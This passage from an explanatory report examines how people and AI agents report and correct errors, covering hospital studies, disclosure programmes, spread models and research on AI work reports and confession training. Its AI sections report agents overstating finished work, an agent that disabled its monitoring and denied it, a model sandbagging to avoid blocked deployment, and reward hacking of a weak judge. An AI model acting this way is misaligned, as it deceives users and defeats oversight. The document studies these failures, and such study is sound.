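Results from a third group of teams raise further doubts about this explanation. These teams received a shorter version of the error management instructions, without the principles to write down, and it did not improve their perceived error culture. Yet their plans received the highest ratings, and they wrote the most words. They averaged 542, compared with 527 for teams given the full instructions and 447 for teams given error avoidance instructions. The short instructions may have encouraged people to talk without changing what they thought of errors.

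Klamar and colleagues suspect that their participants were following instructions rather than adopting a new culture, which might take weeks or months to form. They also measured communication by counting words, which doesn't show whether anyone admitted a mistake or how soon. The experiments suggest that a manager who announces a new attitude to errors will quickly change what people say in a survey, but that this is poor evidence of any other change.

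### Why people wait

Fear of blame is the most obvious reason for delay, and van Dyck and colleagues found examples of it in interviews with 16 Dutch managers. One manager recalled getting angry at people's mistakes as a new supervisor and finding that they became less open, so errors came to light later. In a retail company, workers had to stamp their work with a personal code so that errors could be traced, but some left the stamp off to avoid being identified. A manager in construction said that he accepted errors, but that people who made too many lost their jobs.

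*Understanding Error Culture in Veterinary Medicine* (Montag, Kleinsorgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 33 of 205 veterinary support staff in German-speaking countries (16 percent) said they had concealed an error. 68 percent said they addressed errors openly, and 14 percent said their team covered errors up. The true share of people who have hidden a mistake could well be higher, since the survey asked them to admit to it. The respondents also chose to take part, and some learned of the survey through a social media initiative on error culture, which probably attracts people who already care about the subject. The 16 percent figure counts people who had concealed at least one error, so it does not show what proportion of errors stays hidden or for how long.

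Blame is more dangerous when it comes from someone of higher rank. Veterinary support staff often depend directly on the practice owner, and 31 percent of the survey's respondents felt safe speaking up about errors only sometimes, rarely or never. Montag and colleagues note that systematic research on hierarchy in veterinary error culture is still lacking, so the survey cannot show that rank was the reason. People can also stay silent in front of a superior because of misplaced confidence, as happened on Southwest Flight 1455.

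Other people, like the medical student who kept quiet about the unsterilised catheter site, wait because they aren't sure anything is wrong. Van Dyck and colleagues cite one of the few studies in this field that measured time, in which Dieter Zapf and colleagues (1992) observed people working with computers. Errors that came from a lack of knowledge or from misreading feedback took longer to handle than slips of habit. The study measured handling time, which may include working out what went wrong, rather than the time before telling a colleague. Still, the result suggests that the mistakes people understand least last longest. In a mixed team, a person may also be unsure whether the mistake was theirs or the agent's, and may prefer to find out before saying anything.

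People sometimes report an error late because they hadn't noticed it, rather than because they were reluctant to admit it. One nurse finished a shift at seven in the evening and woke at four in the morning, when she remembered something she had forgotten to tell the colleague who took over her patients. She phoned the unit almost immediately, nine hours after her shift ended. Because she was unaware of the omission until then, a friendlier manager could not have shortened the delay, though a checklist at the handoff might have.

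### The quick private fix

The nurse's phone call comes from *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003). Tucker and Edmondson observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures, from missing medicines to patients prepared for procedures they did not need. Their main finding was that, for 93 percent of the problems they met, the nurses did what was necessary to continue caring for the patient and told nobody who could have removed the cause. One nurse ran out of clean linen on a night shift, took some from another unit, and brought back extra sets for her colleagues. The supply department never heard of the shortage, and the other unit was left with less linen.

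The nurses were conscientious. Tucker and Edmondson had mostly chosen hospitals known for excellent nursing, and nine out of ten nurses they followed for a whole shift stayed on without pay, for an average of 45 minutes. The nurses lost about 33 minutes per shift to failures of this kind and had no time to pursue the causes. Most of those interviewed also enjoyed solving problems by themselves, and 70 percent believed that their manager expected them to cope alone, so raising a small problem could look like incompetence. When they did need help, they tended to ask someone they were close to instead of the person best placed to correct the problem.

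A nurse on a cancer ward seemed to feel that she had to apologise for speaking up. An inexperienced nurse from intensive care had moved a sleeping child to the ward and left a special bed there, although the ward nurse had protested. Half an hour later, the intensive care manager phoned to ask for the bed. The ward nurse could have just sent it back, but she called the manager to explain what had happened. She began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

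The 93 percent figure mostly describes obstacles such as missing supplies, which made up 166 of the 194 failures. Only 28 were errors, of which about 11 were the observed nurse's own mistakes and 5 were other people's. People might report a wrong dose more readily than a missing sheet, or less readily, since a missing sheet is nobody's fault. The study is therefore strong evidence that busy people fix the immediate problem, but weaker evidence about how they treat their own mistakes. In the veterinary survey, 55 percent of respondents said they try to correct errors themselves, which may indicate a similar habit with actual errors.

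A private fix is quick for the person who makes it, so it is easy to mistake for good practice. Suppose the manager at the wholesaler had noticed that 12,000 orders was impossible, typed 1,200 into a personal copy of the forecast and bought the right amount of stock. This would have delayed the purchase by a few minutes, but the file, the summary and the original forecast would still have been wrong, and the next person to use them would have had no warning.

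This is a reason to judge a team by how soon it reports an error to the people who use its work, as well as by how soon it fixes the error. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend time where the work happens, help trace causes, and act on what people report. One nurse said that colleagues on her floor used to suggest changes but stopped because nobody listened.

Formal reporting does not always help, because a report can go up the hierarchy without reaching the people at risk. In *Learning from patient safety incidents*, a study of a method for discussing incidents on the ward, nurses described their existing reporting system as a closed loop between the reporter and management. Management shared summaries, but the nurses knew little about the incidents their colleagues had reported. By contrast, an interviewee in *Experience of learning from everyday work in daily safety huddles*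 recalled a mistake with a drug that came in two dilutions. The staff discussed it at a short daily meeting, and when it almost happened again, a nurse who remembered the discussion intervened before the patient received the drug. This is a single anecdote, but it illustrates how acknowledging an error can help colleagues who had no part in it.

### Telling the people who were harmed

In another rare case from medicine, researchers compared an organisation's results before and after it changed its policy on admitting errors. In 2001 the University of Michigan's health system began to investigate patients' injuries actively, tell patients when its care had been at fault, and offer them compensation. Many hospitals had avoided such admissions for fear of lawsuits.

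Allen Kachalia and colleagues examined claims from 1995 to 2007 in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (2010). Once the programme was fully in place, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient encounters. Lawsuits, which hospitals had feared would increase, fell from 2.13 to 0.75 per 100,000. The median time to resolve a reported claim fell from about 16 months to 11, and total liability costs fell by 59 percent.

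However, there was no comparison hospital, and malpractice claims were falling throughout Michigan in the later years of the study, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the programme. The health system also employs its own doctors and insures itself, so it can admit fault and pay without negotiating with outside doctors and insurers, which many other hospitals cannot do. And the policy combined investigation, admission and compensation, so the figures do not show which of them persuaded patients not to sue.

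The Michigan study does measure time, but only from when the hospital learns of a claim, which may be months after the injury. The published comparison does not include how long staff had known about an error before anyone told the patient, although that is the delay an early admission is supposed to shorten.

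## Whether AI agents report errors, and how teammates respond

Fear of blame leads human staff to conceal errors. It should matter less for AI agents, which have no careers to protect, but they can still hand over faulty work without warning anyone. A team needs its agents to report their own errors without being asked, point out their teammates' errors, and answer truthfully when somebody asks. An agent may do one of these well and the others badly, so researchers have to test them separately.

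### What agents leave out of their reports

When a coding agent finishes a job, it writes a report, which may be all a busy developer reads. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with records of what the agents had done. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37 percent).

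They also analyzed 339 claims from cases in which a user had objected and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of these, 69 percent overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the work to the wrong place, so the user's request was unfinished. The false claim was easy to believe because everything else had gone well.

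Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026), in *Multi-step SWE*, gave nine models long programming tasks and graded every step, mostly with hidden tests. In 52 percent of the failed steps, the agent reported that the work was complete and named no shortcoming. In another 26 percent it named specific problems but stopped anyway. Agents also gave a clean report in 73 percent of the steps they passed. Since 65 percent of all steps failed, the chance that a step with a clean report had failed was

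$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.52}{0.65 \times 0.52 + 0.35 \times 0.73} \approx 0.57.$$

When an agent's report mentioned no gaps, the chance that its step had failed fell only from 65 to 57 percent. For Claude Opus 5.5, it fell from 43 to 26 percent. That model mentioned gaps in 68 percent of its failed steps, while no model outside the Claude family did so in more than 37 percent. A report that mentions no gaps is better evidence of sound work if the agent usually admits them.

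Many agents don't report errors because they never notice them. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a test in which coding agents extend a program in stages, agents overlooked earlier errors in 94.9 percent of the stages that followed a failure. They noticed an error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Zeng and colleagues also describe agents that saw signs of a defect but dismissed them. One agent found an invalid value where the documentation specified zero, accepted it because the older code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

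Agents seem to misreport less on small jobs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent configurations on small programming jobs that each had a shortcut that looked like a finished solution. In 12 runs, most configurations never took the shortcut and then reported the job as done, while Codex and Gemini CLI did so twice. These results don't contradict the high rates of misreporting in longer tasks, because an agent can check a small job much more easily than several hours of work.

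### Training a model to confess

Ordinary training can discourage a model from admitting errors. If a judge rewards answers that look complete, a model that mentions its shortcut may lose reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to avoid this. After answering, the model is prompted for a second output, called a confession. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and names any uncertainties. A separate judge scores the confession for accuracy and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. The model can therefore keep its reward for a faulty answer and earn another by admitting the fault.

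A model might also try to fool the second judge, but Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why they expect honesty to earn more reward. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that a proper solution has a 10 percent chance of passing the tests, while a trick has a 50 percent chance of fooling the first judge. The trick is then more likely to be rewarded as an answer. In the confession, a lie might again succeed half the time, but the model can instead show exactly how the trick worked. If the second judge accepts that account more than half the time, confessing earns more reward than lying.

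OpenAI tested the idea by training a model with a deliberately weak judge grading its answers. The model had to write sentences of a set length, and it learned to fool the judge more and more often by putting "(12)" after sentences that did not have 12 words. An equally weak judge graded the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure.

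In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and did not confess to it in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. As OpenAI defines it, this is a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. The share of misbehaviour that stays hidden is higher:

$$\Pr[\text{no confession} \mid \text{misbehaviour}] = \frac{0.044}{\Pr[\text{misbehaviour}]}.$$

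If the model misbehaved in 20 percent of its answers, for example, it would have left 22 percent of those cases unconfessed.

OpenAI charts false confessions but does not state an average rate. *Did you lie?* (2026) gives figures for other models that did not have this training. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct confessed to four habits that nobody had trained into it, such as making up citations, on 17.5 to 20 percent of the relevant questions. For two Qwen models, the rate was 0 to 2.5 percent. False confessions also cause problems, because someone has to check work that was sound, and people may stop taking confessions seriously.

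According to OpenAI, nearly all the missed confessions came from real confusion, because either the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. Confession training may therefore do little about the unnoticed errors that dominate in *FeatureArc*. A newer version of the training made models more likely to state clearly that they had failed, but results seemed to get worse on a test in which a model had a reason to score badly on purpose. In most of the misses on that test, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would have prevented its deployment. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may confess only to problems that people think to ask about.

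How often a model admits failure can also change during later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that already reported failures and trained it on arithmetic puzzles, rewarding only correct solutions. They repeated the procedure 20 times. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26 to 90 percent. The researchers also ran eight tests, each continuing ten runs from a single saved midpoint, with only the later random sampling differing between runs. In the most extreme test, the runs ended with admission rates between 11 and 88 percent.

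A penalty for drifting from the original model on failed answers halved the spread between runs but reduced the number of puzzles solved. Smaller experiments with Gemma and Phi models did not show such a large spread, so the problem isn't universal. Still, a company that updates its agents cannot assume they will admit errors as often as before just because their accuracy is stable.

### When somebody asks

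An AI agent confesses only when asked. Software can ask automatically after every task. Without such software, a person has to ask, and the agent may answer falsely. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent removed a monitoring tool and then falsely told the user that it had not.

Developers can also train models directly to admit errors when asked. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) used short exchanges in which a model answers a factual question and the user then asks whether the answer was true. If the model had wrongly given "apoptosis" as the term for cell death caused by injury, the training example had it admit the mistake. But just asking "are you sure?" can make models abandon right answers, so a model that admits an error has not necessarily made one.

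It may be safer to compare the agent's report with its log. When Yang and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to find unfaithful claims in a report, it caught 60 percent of them. When the same model checked for each kind of false claim they had identified, it caught 87 percent, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. The wholesaler could run a check like this before passing on a summary, without relying on the agent that wrote it.

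Such a check could also save time later. After a user challenged a false claim, dealing with it took a median of three user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent activity. The mean was 12.7 minutes because a few cases took far longer. These times exclude what users spent reading, thinking and testing.

### Reporting a teammate's error

Scoring methods can count an agent's report of a teammate's mistake as a hallucination. In June 2026, Carson Rodrigues reported that AI agents hallucinated more when they could read all of one another's messages, and concluded that wrong values were spreading between them. Rodrigues withdrew that conclusion in *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), after rescoring the outputs of a later version of the experiment. The experiment had no human participants.

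Three agents planned a trip. One made the itinerary, one handled bookings and one advised on weather and local conditions. The booking agent's instructions contained the wrong destination. An automatic judge compared each output with six facts and flagged contradictions. When the agents could read each other's messages, the share of facts it flagged rose from 29 to 55 percent.

The judge did not distinguish between an agent that planned a trip to the wrong city and one that warned the others that the city was wrong. In October, three other AI judges relabelled the same outputs, separating wrong values that an agent stated as its own from those it attributed to somebody else. The table shows the results for agents that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5.

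| Share of facts with a wrong value | No messages | All messages shared |
|---|---|---|
| Stated as the agent's own | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Attributed to another source | 14.8% | 36.9% |
| Total | 27.3% | 47.3% |

Nearly all the increase came from reports of somebody else's error. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another agent or source, one gave the right destination, and none adopted the wrong one.

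These labels come from AI judges, and no person has checked them yet. The prompts also invited agents to point out conflicts, but agents still reported conflicts in new trials without it in November. In the trials that kept the invitation, sharing messages lowered the proportion of wrong values stated as fact by 5 percentage points if two judges had to agree, and raised it by 1.6 points if one judge was enough. Agents may therefore have adopted some wrong values, though far fewer than the original score implied.

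If developers used the original scoring to choose or train agents, they could end up favoring agents that keep quiet about each other's mistakes. Suppose the planning agent keeps Barcelona in the itinerary and warns the team that the booking agent has Lisbon. The judge counts an error. If the planning agent writes only "Barcelona", it gets a perfect score, but the booking agent goes on to reserve flights to Lisbon.

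### Whether an apology restores trust

Once an agent has admitted an error, its teammates have to decide how far to rely on it. Most early research on this question used robots. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), people took part in a simulated office evacuation with a robot that had already made a mistake. The robot apologised, promised to do better, or gave further reasons to trust it. More people followed it if it did this during the emergency, when they were deciding whether to follow it again, than if it did so right after the mistake.

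The experiment measured trust, but a team also needs to hear about an error before the next handoff, so the result isn't a reason to delay bad news. An agent can report the error at once and mention it again when a teammate next has to decide whether to rely on its work.

Later studies suggest that apologies have a limited effect on trust. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes mixed results for apologies, denials, promises and explanations, and notes that these repairs did not restore trust to its earlier level. In the paper's own experiment, the robot instead explains itself while the problem is happening. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies in which the robot takes responsibility can restore more trust than denials, and a denial is sometimes worse than no response. Apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective as mistakes accumulate, and a broken promise damages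 trust more than simpler repairs do.

Research on chatbots is less developed. Users in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) generally preferred apologies that explained the error, but disagreed about which kind of apology was appropriate after a hallucination. The chatbot always apologised, so the study cannot show whether an apology works better than a correction without one.

Evidence from real teams of people and AI agents gives little reason to expect people to forgive an agent quickly. Yang and colleagues found dissatisfaction in 40 percent of user messages in conversations where a coding agent admitted a false claim, compared with 18 percent in other sessions. The share was still 31 percent after excluding the messages that first challenged the claim. Some of these users were annoyed because the program was still broken, so their dissatisfaction is weak evidence of how people respond to an admission.

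Restored trust is useful only if the agent deserves it. Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, warn that people tend to trust robots beyond their abilities. *When Robots Say No* describes a navigation experiment in which blaming external factors restored the most trust. An agent trained to regain users' trust could therefore learn to blame external factors, such as the file it was given, even when they didn't cause the error.

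An apology also doesn't fix the faulty work, and an agent may acknowledge a correction without acting on it. In the programming tasks set by Zeng and colleagues, agents passed 70 percent of the steps that followed a success but only 14 percent of those that followed a failure. Part of this gap must be because some tasks were harder than others, but agents were also building on their own defective code. After an agent admits an error, its teammates have better reason to trust a repair that passes an independent test than a well-worded apology.

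### Who gets the blame

People in mixed teams may also hesitate to report an agent's error if they expect to be held responsible for it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four studies in which about 1,800 participants read about a harmful mistake by a two-member team in a bank. The first member was an employee, and the second was either another employee or an AI system. The story didn't show which member had caused the mistake. Participants rated the first employee's responsibility from 0 to 100.

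Participants assigned between 7 and 14 more points to an employee whose teammate was an AI than to one whose teammate was a person. The difference remained when participants imagined themselves as the employee. In the last study, they gave themselves 55.6 points when working with an AI and 45.3 when working with a person. Participants saw the AI as less autonomous, which seems to explain at least part of the difference.

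The studies measured responsibility, not whether people would report the mistake. More responsibility could make a person keep quiet, or it could make the person feel obliged to speak up. As a simple model, let $B$ be the blame a person expects for reporting an error now, $L$ the blame if it comes out later, $q$ the chance that it does, and $V$ the value the person places on preventing harm. Reporting is then the better choice if

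$$V > \lambda\,(B - qL),$$

where $\lambda$ is larger in a team with an AI because the person carries more of the responsibility. If the error would probably stay hidden, $B$ exceeds $qL$, and a larger $\lambda$ makes silence more tempting. If it would probably come out and the blame would then be worse, a larger $\lambda$ makes early reporting more attractive. Agents often leave detailed logs, which increase $q$ if somebody reads them. A manager can also lower $B$ by not blaming people who promptly report an agent's mistake.

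## How delay changes the number of people and agents affected

Reporting an error a day later may do no extra harm, or it may give the error time to reach everyone in the organisation, depending on how many others use it in the meantime and whether they pass it on. The calculations below apply to both people and AI agents, but most of the rates in them are invented because nobody has measured them in a mixed team.

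### Steady use, growth and saturation

If three people an hour look up the wrong total in the clerk's file and none of them passes it on, the error affects 12 people after four hours and 24 after eight. Doubling the delay doubles the number of people affected, because each hour adds three more.

Delay is more dangerous when the people and agents who adopt the error also spread it. In the spread equation, an error that few contributors have adopted multiplies by about

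$$g = (1-\delta)+\beta\rho(A)$$

per round. If $g$ is 1.5, one contributor with the error becomes about 11 after six rounds and 26 after eight. Doubling the delay from six rounds to twelve squares the number, to about 130. Correcting the error one round sooner always spares a third of the contributors who would otherwise have it. That is one contributor out of three early on, but 43 out of 130 later.

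A small team soon runs out of members who can still adopt the error. In the earlier example of five agents who all read each other and never drop an error, coverage reaches 95 percent after three rounds. Further delay adds almost no new adopters, but the agents keep building on the error. The last column of the table assumes that each agent with the error writes one document per round.

| Delay in rounds | Steady use, three people per round | Growth by 1.5 per round | Agents with the error, team of five | Faulty documents, team of five |
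|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 12 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 16.2 |
| 8 | 24 | 25.6 | 5.0 | 36.2 |

The growing error affects fewer people than the steady one until the eighth round, so an early count of those affected is a poor guide to which error is more urgent. In the team of five, a correction has to come within about the first two rounds to keep many members from adopting the error. If agents complete a round in a minute, few people could react that quickly, but someone who notices the error an hour later can still prevent five faulty documents a minute.

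These figures are averages, so a single contributor with an error may drop it before anyone else picks it up. Real use is also rarely steady, as the wholesaler's case showed. The table counts everyone equally, although the manager's purchase did more harm than either agent's document.

### How soon contributors must drop an error

Slightly faster correction can matter a great deal when $g$ is close to 1. Suppose $\beta\rho(A)$ is 0.6. With a recovery rate of 0.5, the average number of contributors with the error is multiplied by 1.1 each round, and with a recovery rate of 0.7 it is multiplied by 0.9. If one contributor starts with the error, after 20 rounds the average is 6.7 in the slower team and 0.12 in the faster one, where the error has probably disappeared.

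The recovery rate can also be expressed as a time, because a contributor keeps an error for an average of $1/\delta$ rounds. The error therefore grows at first if

$$\frac{1}{\delta} > \frac{1}{\beta\rho(A)}.$$

In this example the limit is 1.67 rounds, or about 100 minutes if a round takes an hour. The error spreads if contributors keep it for two hours on average, and dies out if they keep it for 86 minutes.

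The AI teams that Xie and colleagues studied were far from this limit. Their fits for two teams without safeguards imply $\beta\rho(A)$ values of 0.73 and 0.78. To stop the growth, agents would have had to drop the error within about 1.4 rounds on average in the first team and 1.3 in the second. At the fitted recovery rates, they would have kept it for about 12 and 10 rounds, so slightly faster recovery would not have been enough.

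Slowing the spread had a larger effect. When the researchers screened messages in the first of these teams, using the least thorough of their three settings, the growth factor fell from 1.65 to 1.12 per round. At those rates, the number of contributors with the error doubles in 6.1 rounds instead of 1.4. If a person needs six rounds to respond, about twice the original number of contributors would have the error by then, whereas without screening the whole team might have it.

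The threshold assumes that $\beta$ and $\delta$ are constant, and Xie and colleagues describe their version as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk. It also assumes that contributors drop the error one by one and can pick it up again. If a single message persuades everyone to drop the error for good, the threshold no longer matters, and the damage depends on how far the error has spread by the time the message arrives.

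### Contaminated work before an intervention

Xie and colleagues also varied the timing of an intervention in a team made up only of AI agents. They intervened at step 2, 4 or 6 and measured how much erroneous context the team had produced by then, which they call accumulated polluted rounds. The counts were 1.0, 2.9 and 3.9. One polluted round at every step after the first would have given 1, 3 and 5, so the contamination grew at a fairly steady pace or slowed slightly.

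The researchers present these counts as evidence of consensus inertia, their term for a team's growing resistance to correction. However, the counts stop at the intervention, so they don't measure resistance. The count for step 6 would be 3.9 whether the correction worked at once or failed completely. To measure resistance, the researchers would have had to count how long the agents went on using the error afterwards. The idea is still plausible, because by step 6 a correction may conflict with assumptions, code and test criteria that agree with each other only because they rest on the same error.

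The intervention also went to the architect at steps 2 and 6 but to the quality engineer at step 4. The test therefore shows how much more faulty material a team has been exposed to by the time a late correction arrives, but not whether late corrections are less effective.

### Whether late repairs take more work

More faulty material could at least mean more repair work. Software engineers have long believed this about their own errors. McConnell (2001) gives a rule of thumb that defects introduced early in a project cost 10 to 100 times as much to remove late in the project as they do soon after they arise. The reasoning is that one wrong sentence in the requirements can shape hundreds of lines of code, dozens of tests and many pages of documentation.

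In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) tested whether defects take longer to fix when they are removed later, using data from 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. The developers were all people, in teams with a median size of six. The developers logged the phases in which each defect entered the product and was removed, and the time they spent. The researchers estimated repair time by dividing the total time spent on each review or test by the number of defects it removed. The table gives median minutes per defect.

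| Defect introduced in | First review | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

Repair times in the study did not rise anywhere near tenfold, even for the slowest tenth of repairs. Only one increase was statistically significant, from 8 minutes to 24 for planning errors that lasted until unit testing. For requirements errors, 90 percent of repairs took at most 42 minutes at the first review and at most 126 minutes in the system test.

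Still, every later figure in the table is higher than the first in its row. The test required 99 percent confidence and an effect that was not small, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase. The study is good evidence against a large and universal increase in repair time, but weaker evidence that delay makes no difference.

The older evidence for the steep curve is hard to check. Menzies and colleagues traced nearly every citation back to a 1981 book by Barry Boehm and his related work. The book drew on large systems of the 1970s, and the underlying data are not available. A later NASA report listed nine "studies" of the effect, but only one used real project data and several others were invented examples. *I \*\*\*\*ing hate Science* (2021), from the newsletter Computer Things, discusses another popular chart, credited to the "IBM Systems Sciences Institute". Laurent Bossavit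 searched for the source and found that the institute, if it existed, was an internal training programme.

The same newsletter also criticises the Menzies study. Every project used the Team Software Process, a demanding method that makes developers review their work early and often, so the results may not apply to less careful teams. Two of the paper's authors disclose that they worked for the institute that developed the method. Studies in this field also define defects differently, and some count misspelled words. After further reading, *Computer Things* tentatively concludes that bugs found late cost more. The bugs that take longest to fix tend to be design problems, such as features that interfere with each other, and these are easier to catch before anyone writes the code. However, they may be expensive because they are design problems, not because they have been there longer.

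Derek Jones's blog post *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (Shape of Code, 2021) is more direct counter-evidence. Jones plotted about 7,000 defects from one safety-critical project and found that repair time rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its detection. A defect found four phases later would take about twice as long to repair as one found after a single phase. Jones assumed that all phases were equally far apart, but he expects a better model would still show an upward trend.

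*The CESAW dataset* (Jones and Nichols, 2021) explains where this data came from. The project also used the Team Software Process, so the method does not always remove the effect. Jones still considers the claims of enormous increases discredited, and adds that early detection has costs too. People who won't read a requirements document may be willing to try a running program.

Before release, the cost of repair probably rises with delay in some projects, but by much less than the rule of thumb suggests. The effect after release is less certain, because the Menzies data end before delivery. Menzies and colleagues mention that workshop participants from Toshiba and IBM reported that defects in large projects cost 137 and 117 times as much to fix after delivery as early on, but no one can check these figures.

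None of this measures the harm an error does before it is corrected. The clerk's correction would have taken five minutes on Monday too. The extra harm from waiting was the purchase and the documents based on the figure.

### Corrections that chase an error

If the clerk doesn't know who used the figure, the correction may have to pass from colleague to colleague, as the error did. Suppose the number of people who have heard the error grows by a factor of 1.5 per round and the number who have heard the correction doubles. If the correction starts $D$ rounds late, its audience catches up after

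$$t = \frac{D\ln 2}{\ln 2-\ln 1.5} \approx 2.4D$$

rounds. With a delay of two rounds, this happens when each message has reached about 7 people. With a delay of four rounds, it happens at about 50. Even a faster correction pays heavily for a late start. This calculation ignores any interference between the two messages, which more detailed models include.

*It is hard to kill fake news* (van der Hofstad and Shneer, 2023) models an error that starts at one point in a large random network and a correction that starts from the same point, either at the same time or later. Each takes a random time to cross a link. Anyone who hears the correction believes it immediately, stops spreading the error and spreads the correction instead, which is an optimistic assumption.

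Suppose that someone who hears the news from one contact can pass it to $m$ others on average, and that the correction crosses links $c$ times as fast as the error, where $c$ is above 1. If the crossing times follow an exponential distribution, the error has some chance of outrunning the correction indefinitely when

$$\frac{4c}{(1+c)^2} > \frac{1}{m}.$$

With two onward contacts per person, the correction must travel 5.8 times as fast as the error to remove that chance, and with three, 9.9 times as fast. One path along which the correction happens to be slow is enough for the error to keep spreading, and a well-connected network has many paths.

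An error that escapes in this way may still affect only a small part of the network. As long as the correction spreads faster overall, the error's share tends towards zero as the network grows. The proof suggests an upper limit of roughly $n^{1/c}$ people in a network of $n$. If the correction is twice as fast ($c = 2$), that would be on the order of 100 people out of 10,000. If the error spreads faster than the correction, it can reach a fixed share of the network, however large the network is. Van der Hofstad and Shneer conclude that, at equal speeds, it is impossible to eliminate the error "unless it is done in the first few steps".

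A fixed delay at the start doesn't change these thresholds, but it lets the error reach more people before the correction catches up. The thresholds also depend on the shape of the network. *Chase-Escape Percolation on the 2D Square Lattice* (2020) discusses a similar chase on a square grid, where an error can survive only if it spreads at more than about half the speed of the correction. An error has fewer ways to escape on a grid, because a person's contacts soon lead back to people who have already heard the news. The results for random networks describe very large groups, so they are more relevant to a company with thousands of agents than to a team of five.

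Organisations can avoid much of the work of chasing an error if they record where each contributor got a figure. *Information Spread with Error Correction* (2021) models a network whose members repeatedly check their version of a message against another member's. The network settles in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of its size if members always check with whoever originally gave them the message, but the number can grow in proportion to the size itself if they check with a random neighbour. For 1,000 members, ignoring constant factors, this could mean about 10 rounds rather than 1,000. An agent at the wholesaler would follow the faster rule by rechecking the file it copied from.

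Early action also works better in simulations of social media, where people spread the false claims. *Measuring receptivity to misinformation at scale on a social media platform* simulated warning labels, obstacles to sharing and reduced visibility for false news articles on Twitter. The more hours passed between publication and intervention, the less each measure reduced exposure among the users most likely to believe the article.

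The time available to correct an error varies widely, though. In *Effects of Intervention Timing on Health-Related Fake News* (Gwon, Jeong and colleagues, 2024), a simulated false story about a cancer treatment in South Korea lasted 278 days without intervention. An extra day's delay matters much less there than among agents that exchange messages every minute.

Fast correction also works better alongside other measures. *Combining interventions to reduce the spread of viral misinformation* (Bak-Coleman, Kennedy and colleagues, 2022) applied a model of viral spread to 10.5 million tweets and found that popular measures were often ineffective on their own. According to the news report *How managers of social media platforms could slow the spread of misinformation* (2022), removing false posts as soon as someone identifies them, suspending repeat offenders and adding warnings could together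 reduce misinformation by about 53 percent. Because that figure combines all three measures, it does not show how much more misinformation would spread with each hour of delay in removal.

In all these chase models, people who receive a correction either accept it or at least become less likely to spread the error. *Network imitation sustains misinformation despite a corrective factual field* (2026) drops that assumption. In its model, people imitate each other while a constant factual signal pulls them towards the truth. Misinformation can persist even if nobody is more attached to the error than to the fact. With the same preferences and strength of influence, the network can settle into any of several states, depending on its earlier opinions. In such a network, a late correction could fail even if it would have succeeded earlier.

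## Why a correction can arrive and still not take effect

People and AI agents may accept a correction and still produce work that contains the error. Suppose a correction reaches a share $r$ of the error's users, and each user who receives it revises the affected work with probability $v$. The share of users whose work stays wrong is then

$$1 - rv.$$

If the clerk at the wholesaler tells the manager and both agents, $r$ is 1. Two Gemini models revised their code after a correction at a rate of 0.864. If $v$ is the same here, about 14 percent of the work would still be wrong, however quickly the clerk sent the message.

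A correction can fail because earlier work already depends on the error, an agent's memory holds both the error and the correction, the error keeps arriving from other sources, or a group has agreed on it. The experiments on AI models below had no human team members. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people, but nobody seems to have measured it in teams of people and AI agents.

### Work that already has the wrong shape

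In *Clarification Is Not Correction*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) gave two older Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, short tasks in writing, planning and coding. Each task began with an ambiguous request, and a later message settled what the user wanted. The paper gives the example of a user who asks for help with a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting, then learns that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a product launch failed. It adds the causes of the failure but keeps a residue of its first assumption, the reassuring tone that would have suited a board.

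Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge, scoring each final answer for traces of the abandoned interpretation. A score of 0 means no trace. Scores can exceed 1, so they are not percentages. The table's residue and success columns come from one experiment, and the other two columns come from another.

| Task | Residue | Met the corrected request | Acknowledged the correction | Revised the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
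| Writing | 0.125 | 69.3% | 84.0% | 94.3% |
| Planning | 0.141 | 37.5% | 96.4% | 93.3% |
| Coding | 0.256 | 24.4% | 93.5% | 86.4% |

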